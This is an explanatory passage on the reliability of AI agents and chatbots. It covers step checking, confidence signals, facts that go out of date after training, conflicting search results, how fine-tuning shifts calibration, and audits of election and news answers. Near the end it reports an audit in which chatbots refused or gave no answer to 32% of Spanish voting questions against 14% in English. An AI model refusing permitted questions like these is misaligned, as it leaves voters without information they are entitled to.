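In principle, checking each step can prevent errors from accumulating. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each with a 99% chance of being correct, and a check catches four in five errors in time to correct them. The chance of finishing with no uncorrected errors rises from 61% to 90%. But if the check also wrongly flags 5% of the correct steps, the average run has two or three false alarms.

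The agent's own confidence is a poor basis for such checks. In the coding study, confidence usually fell as the work went on (in 97% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5), but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Li and colleagues found that letting the agent finish, then restarting the task if its final confidence was low, worked better than intervening during the run. Restarting requires a complete second attempt, and it can't undo anything the agent has already done outside the system.

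Splitting a task into separate parts limits the damage from an early error, but does not necessarily make an error-free result more likely. Suppose the first of ten parts is right 90% of the time, and each later part is right 99% of the time if everything before it is right. All ten are then right 82% of the time. A mistake in the first part may ruin all ten if the later parts build on it, but ruins only that part if they are separate. The 82% stays the same unless splitting also makes the parts easier or lets someone check them. The correlation that Lin and colleagues found in one set of question chains, where the reasoning shared a context, is at most indirect evidence that separation helps.

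Handing doubtful tasks to a person has clearer benefits. When Hathidara let the untrained agent attempt only the half of the tasks on which its early confidence was highest, its success rate rose from 20% to 36%. By that calculation, the agent kept about 90% of its successes, and a person would do the other half of the tasks. Training on outcomes did not improve these figures, but it raised the success rate among the most confident tenth of early steps from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

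The same rule would be less safe for the coding agents. A person who reviewed only code with an estimated chance of success below 70% would miss 72% of the failures if the estimates came from the ordinary review, and 45% if they came from the bug-hunting review. The bug-hunting review costs $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

No single threshold suits every step, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing the expected result of stopping with that of continuing. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of being wrong, and asking a person takes 1 unit of time. If the agent might open the wrong file, which would take 2 units to fix, the expected loss is 0.2 units, and it should carry on. If it might send a confidential email to the wrong person, a loss equivalent to 100 units, the expected loss is 10 units, and it should stop and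 ask.

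## Facts, sources and models that change

Developers set a confidence threshold or grade a set of answers once, then rely on the result for months. In that time facts change, web pages go out of date and companies replace the model, and any of these changes can break a check that worked at first.

### Facts that change after training

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has a cutoff of September 2022. When asked who was governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, the model answered Wolf, who held the office at the cutoff, but Shapiro had since replaced him.

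Good calibration at the cutoff does not prevent this. Suppose a model names the holders of 100 such offices with 95% confidence, and 95 of the answers are right at the cutoff. If offices change hands at a constant rate of ρ = 0.2 a year, or once in five years on average, the share still unchanged after t years is

e^(−ρt).

After two years this is 67%, so about 64 of the 100 answers are still right. The model's stated confidence is still 95%, because it depends on how consistently the training text named each person. Its ECE on these questions has risen from 0 to 0.31.

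A search check can repeat the mistake, as happened with PayPal's CEO. A search for "Governor Tom Wolf" returns years of press releases and news reports that were accurate when published, so a judging model may label the claim supported. Searching for the office instead of the name is more likely to bring up a current page, but the model must still rely on that page over the older ones.

Elbadry and colleagues found that a model's confidence reveals little about such changes. They wrote 3,511 questions from dated records of heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organizations and company owners, and tested six open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Eleven existing methods, including semantic entropy and probes for truthfulness, predicted which facts had changed since the cutoff with average AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.56. This is a hard test for methods designed to find errors rather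 than changes, but they also missed many errors. For example, an entropy threshold at the 80th percentile let through 55% of the answers that named an earlier holder when the fact had since changed again.

A probe trained to detect changed facts reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93. The model can't contain news from after its training, so the probe presumably picks up signs that a change was due, such as how often an office had changed hands before. On facts with at least one earlier change, a formula based only on that rate, 1 − e^(−ρt), had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.91 for the probe. The probe therefore uses more than the rate of change, but Elbadry and colleagues could not establish what else it uses.

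#### Knowing a change without using it

A later training cutoff does not fully solve the problem. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, so that Bình Dương, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found that at least 20 had information about the reform. When asked which province an old address was in, 14 of these 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of cases. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised the share to as much as 100%, so the models had the information but did not use it by default. This is probably because their training data contains decades of text with the old addresses and only a few months of text with the new ones.

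Vietnam may be an extreme case. Phan and Nguyen describe an earlier test of four base models on changes of office holder. In just 4% to 10% of those changes, the models favored the older name over a newer one that they had also learned.

#### Results on fast-changing questions

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected questions with changing answers from three benchmarks. FreshQA is the easiest and SealQA the hardest. The experts who wrote SealQA revised each question until leading models consistently failed it. The table shows the share of correct answers.

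| Model | All questions, from memory | All questions, with search | FreshQA, with search | SealQA, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 85.7% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% | 75.5% | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% | 79.6% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% | 71.4% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% | 34.7% | 10.9% |

Search helped every model, but Gemma gained only two percentage points. The percentages imply that the set had only 144 questions, so small differences mean little. Newer models have since replaced most of these models.

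Hu and colleagues looked for the cause of wrong answers by first checking whether the search had returned the necessary evidence. They then reran the model with only the good evidence, and again with that evidence mixed in with other pages. If the model succeeded in the first rerun and failed in the second, the other pages had misled it. This was the main cause of failure for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Usmanova and colleagues had found retrieval to be the main bottleneck in fact-checking, so as models and search engines improve, the main difficulty seems to shift from finding evidence to choosing between conflicting pages.

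### Sources that disagree

How far a retrieved page should change an answer depends on how likely the fact is to have changed and on how informative the page is. The new odds of a change are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the page would be to appear if the change had happened than if it had not. For example, an office might have a 33% chance of having changed hands after two years, or odds of about 1 to 2. The table gives the probability of a change after retrieving each of two pages that name a new governor, assuming that an official page is 99 times as likely to appear if the change is real and an anonymous page only twice as likely.

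| Chance of a change before reading | After the official page | After the anonymous page |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, allowing for the two years | 98% | 50% |
| 5%, ignoring the two years | 84% | 10% |

Readers give both pages too little weight if they forget how much time has passed, and they believe the anonymous page too readily if they trust every page equally.

Language models do not carry out this calculation explicitly. The question, the retrieved text and what the model stored in training all contribute to the scores of the possible next tokens, and the name with the highest score usually becomes the answer. According to earlier research that Phan and Nguyen review, models tend to follow a coherent text that contradicts their memory, but often answer from memory when they receive evidence for both answers.

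Search results often contain evidence for both the current fact and the outdated one. In the study by Walters and colleagues, the snippets for 47 recent sports transfers included the player's current club in 72% of cases and the old one in 70%. Adding search results can therefore produce more outdated answers. Qwen3-8B accepted a false claim that a player was still at his old club in 1 of 50 cases without evidence, and in 16 of 49 cases with a list of search results. Without evidence, the model probably rejected most claims or declined to verify them, whereas a page about the player's past supported the false claim.

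A model's own knowledge may also help it resolve a conflict between sources. Phan and Nguyen gave models one passage from before the Vietnamese reform and one from after it. Small models that did not know of the reform gave outdated answers to 14% to 30% of the questions, while five models that knew of it did so for at most 5%. The five also differed from the small models in size or developer, so their knowledge of the reform may not explain the better results.

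#### When the newest page is wrong

Hu and colleagues found that in two earlier benchmarks, nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct ones, so a model could score well simply by picking the newest. They therefore built a harder test with other kinds of misleading pages.

One example from Hu and colleagues is the record for most Album of the Year awards, which two sound engineers shared until February 2024 with four wins each. An old article that reports the tie is outdated, but a site that republishes it in 2026 makes it look current. A recent page about the performer with the most wins is accurate but answers a different question, and an unreliable page may invent a new record holder. Choosing the newest page guards only against the old article in its original form. Hu and colleagues found that tests made up mainly of outdated pages make such questions seem much easier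 than they are.

Some misleading pages are written by AI. For the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every US county, more than 3,000 in all. The guides frequently contained errors, often because the chatbot cited a site with wrong information that also seemed to have been produced with AI. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. When several sites take their content from the same model, their agreement provides little more evidence than one site would alone.

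Other pages are meant to deceive. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false narratives about three quarters of the time on average. That rate is too low for a reader to treat a chatbot's approval as proof. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion, told NPR that traditional search tools were never neutral either.

### Models that change

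An update to a model could make its confidence scores misleading even if every fact and source stayed the same. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested how ordinary fine-tuning affects these scores. It covered 216 combinations of six models, three tasks (translation, questions about a passage, and school mathematics) and twelve ways of computing confidence from token probabilities or repeated answers.

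The paper uses the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how well confidence ranks outputs by quality, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. This is closer to discrimination than to calibration, the paper's term for it.

After fine-tuning, the score fell in 112 of the 216 combinations and rose in 104, with 43 of the falls and 47 of the rises statistically significant. The score also dropped by as much as 0.29 from one pass through the training data to the next, so the stopping point affects the confidence scores as well as the answers.

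Fine-tuning makes outputs that resemble the training examples more probable, whether or not they are right. Before fine-tuning, one model correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence score of 0.39. Afterwards, it answered that lightning cannot, with a score of 0.70. On two of the three tasks, confidence was higher for questions closer to the training data, but the association was small, so closeness explains only part of the shift in confidence.

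The nearly even split between better and worse may come from how the study scored some measures. Token entropy rises as a model becomes less certain, so it must be reversed to serve as a confidence score. In the published results, the changes for entropy are nearly equal and opposite to those for token probability. For one model, they are −0.638 and +0.626 on passage questions, and +0.467 and −0.467 on mathematics. This suggests that the study did not reverse entropy and some similar measures. If so, when one measure improved, another would appear to get worse, and the split would be close to even whatever fine-tuning did. The size of the changes would still show that a developer can't carry old confidence scores over to a fine-tuned model.

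Different kinds of confidence can also move in opposite directions. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In the table, the arrows point from the base model to the tuned one.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE, from token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 71.8% → 71.7% | 0.044 → 0.213 | 0.408 → 0.298 |
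| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 59.6% → 59.7% | 0.012 → 0.223 | 0.366 → 0.354 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 64.1% → 68.4% | 0.005 → 0.059 | 0.166 → 0.237 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, easy science | 82.2% → 82.2% | 0.080 → 0.085 | 0.330 → 0.085 |

Tuning barely changed Qwen's accuracy on MMLU, but it made the model's token probabilities much less reliable and its stated confidence somewhat more reliable. In the last row, Llama's average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%, which happened to bring it closer to the model's accuracy of 82%. Testing only accuracy would have missed these changes.

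#### The cost of measuring again

An update also breaks the exchangeability that conformal guarantees depend on, so developers need new graded answers for each version. If 90% of the answers above a confidence threshold were right before the update, a developer needs about 680 graded answers from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 85%. At the 10 to 15 cents per claim that Min and colleagues paid for human checking, grading the new version costs $68 to $102. A physician who needs three minutes per answer would take 34 hours to grade it. A developer who wants separate figures for several topics or languages needs a sample of this size for each.

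Reference answers also need updating. Hu and colleagues found that 86% of the annotation errors in their questions arose because the world or the web had changed. Usually the correct answer had changed, and in some cases the cited page no longer supported the answer. A developer who reuses last year's test without checking it may therefore mark a model's up-to-date answer as wrong.

Changing the search tool can matter as much as changing the model. GPT-5.4 did substantially worse with outside search tools than with its built-in one, so developers have to test the whole system whenever they replace part of it.

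### Audits of chatbots in use

Elections raise all of these problems at once, because dates, rules and candidates change and old pages stay online. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* describes an audit of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the US midterms of November 2026. Her nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the audit from the consultancy Dewey Digital, which took its questions from popular Google searches.

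In a sample from October, 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. The rate of wrong or outdated answers varied more between chatbots than between questions, from one in ten for ChatGPT to one in four for Copilot and one in three for Claude.

Some of the companies disputed the findings, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

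Error rates vary widely between audits. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers to election questions contained at least one factual error. In the audit Gardner describes, the rate of clear factual errors across all questions was 5.1%. The two audits used different questions, chatbots and grading rules, so neither figure is a general error rate for chatbots.

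The largest audit of AI assistants' answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that the assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of their answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

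The 45% therefore covers much more than false statements. Results had improved somewhat since the BBC's first round, published in February 2025. The broadcasters wanted to repeat the research regularly, according to the EBU (2025), but no later round seems to have appeared by December 2026. The chatbots have changed several times since, so the figures describe the 2025 versions.

### Dates, recalibration and abstention

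Adding a date to the question is the easiest remedy, and strong evidence supports it, at least for models whose training data covered the change. Many chatbots receive today's date in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede the conversation. Phan and Nguyen compared the two placements using 80 old addresses. With the date in the system prompt and step-by-step reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. When the question began with "as of" and a date, and reasoning was on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Reasoning may explain part of that difference, but for most models the date also worked better in the question than in the system prompt.

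Dates on sources help a model or a reader put conflicting pages in chronological order, provided the dates show when the information was valid and not just when someone posted it.

Recalibration on recent cases corrects the average level of confidence, but there is less direct evidence for it. Its main difficulty is that answers go out of date at different rates. Suppose the model gives the 100 answers about offices, of which 64 are still right, and another 100 about capital cities, of which 95 are right. If it is 95% confident in all 200, a single correction would lower every figure to about 80%, too high for the offices and too low for the capitals. Correcting the two groups separately solves this, but the system then has to recognize which questions have fast-changing answers. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) provides a benchmark for this task. It also found that models did worse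 on questions that require newer information, and that added context helped with changing facts but often harmed answers about stable ones.

This is a reason to look up only the answers most likely to have changed. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that could check 20% of its answers against a current database. The system caught 63% of the outdated answers when it used the probe to choose which to check, 49% when it used the formula based on past changes, and 45% when it used the entropy of the first token. The formula needs no access to the model's internal features, so a developer could use it with a closed model. Every check in the simulation returned the right answer, so a real search would catch fewer errors.

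If no current source is available, the model can abstain, but this may affect some users more than others. In the audit Gardner describes, 32% of Spanish questions about voting led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A chatbot that declines to state a registration deadline can still link to the state's election office. In tests described in States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*, ChatGPT and Google AI directed voters to such official sources less than half the time.
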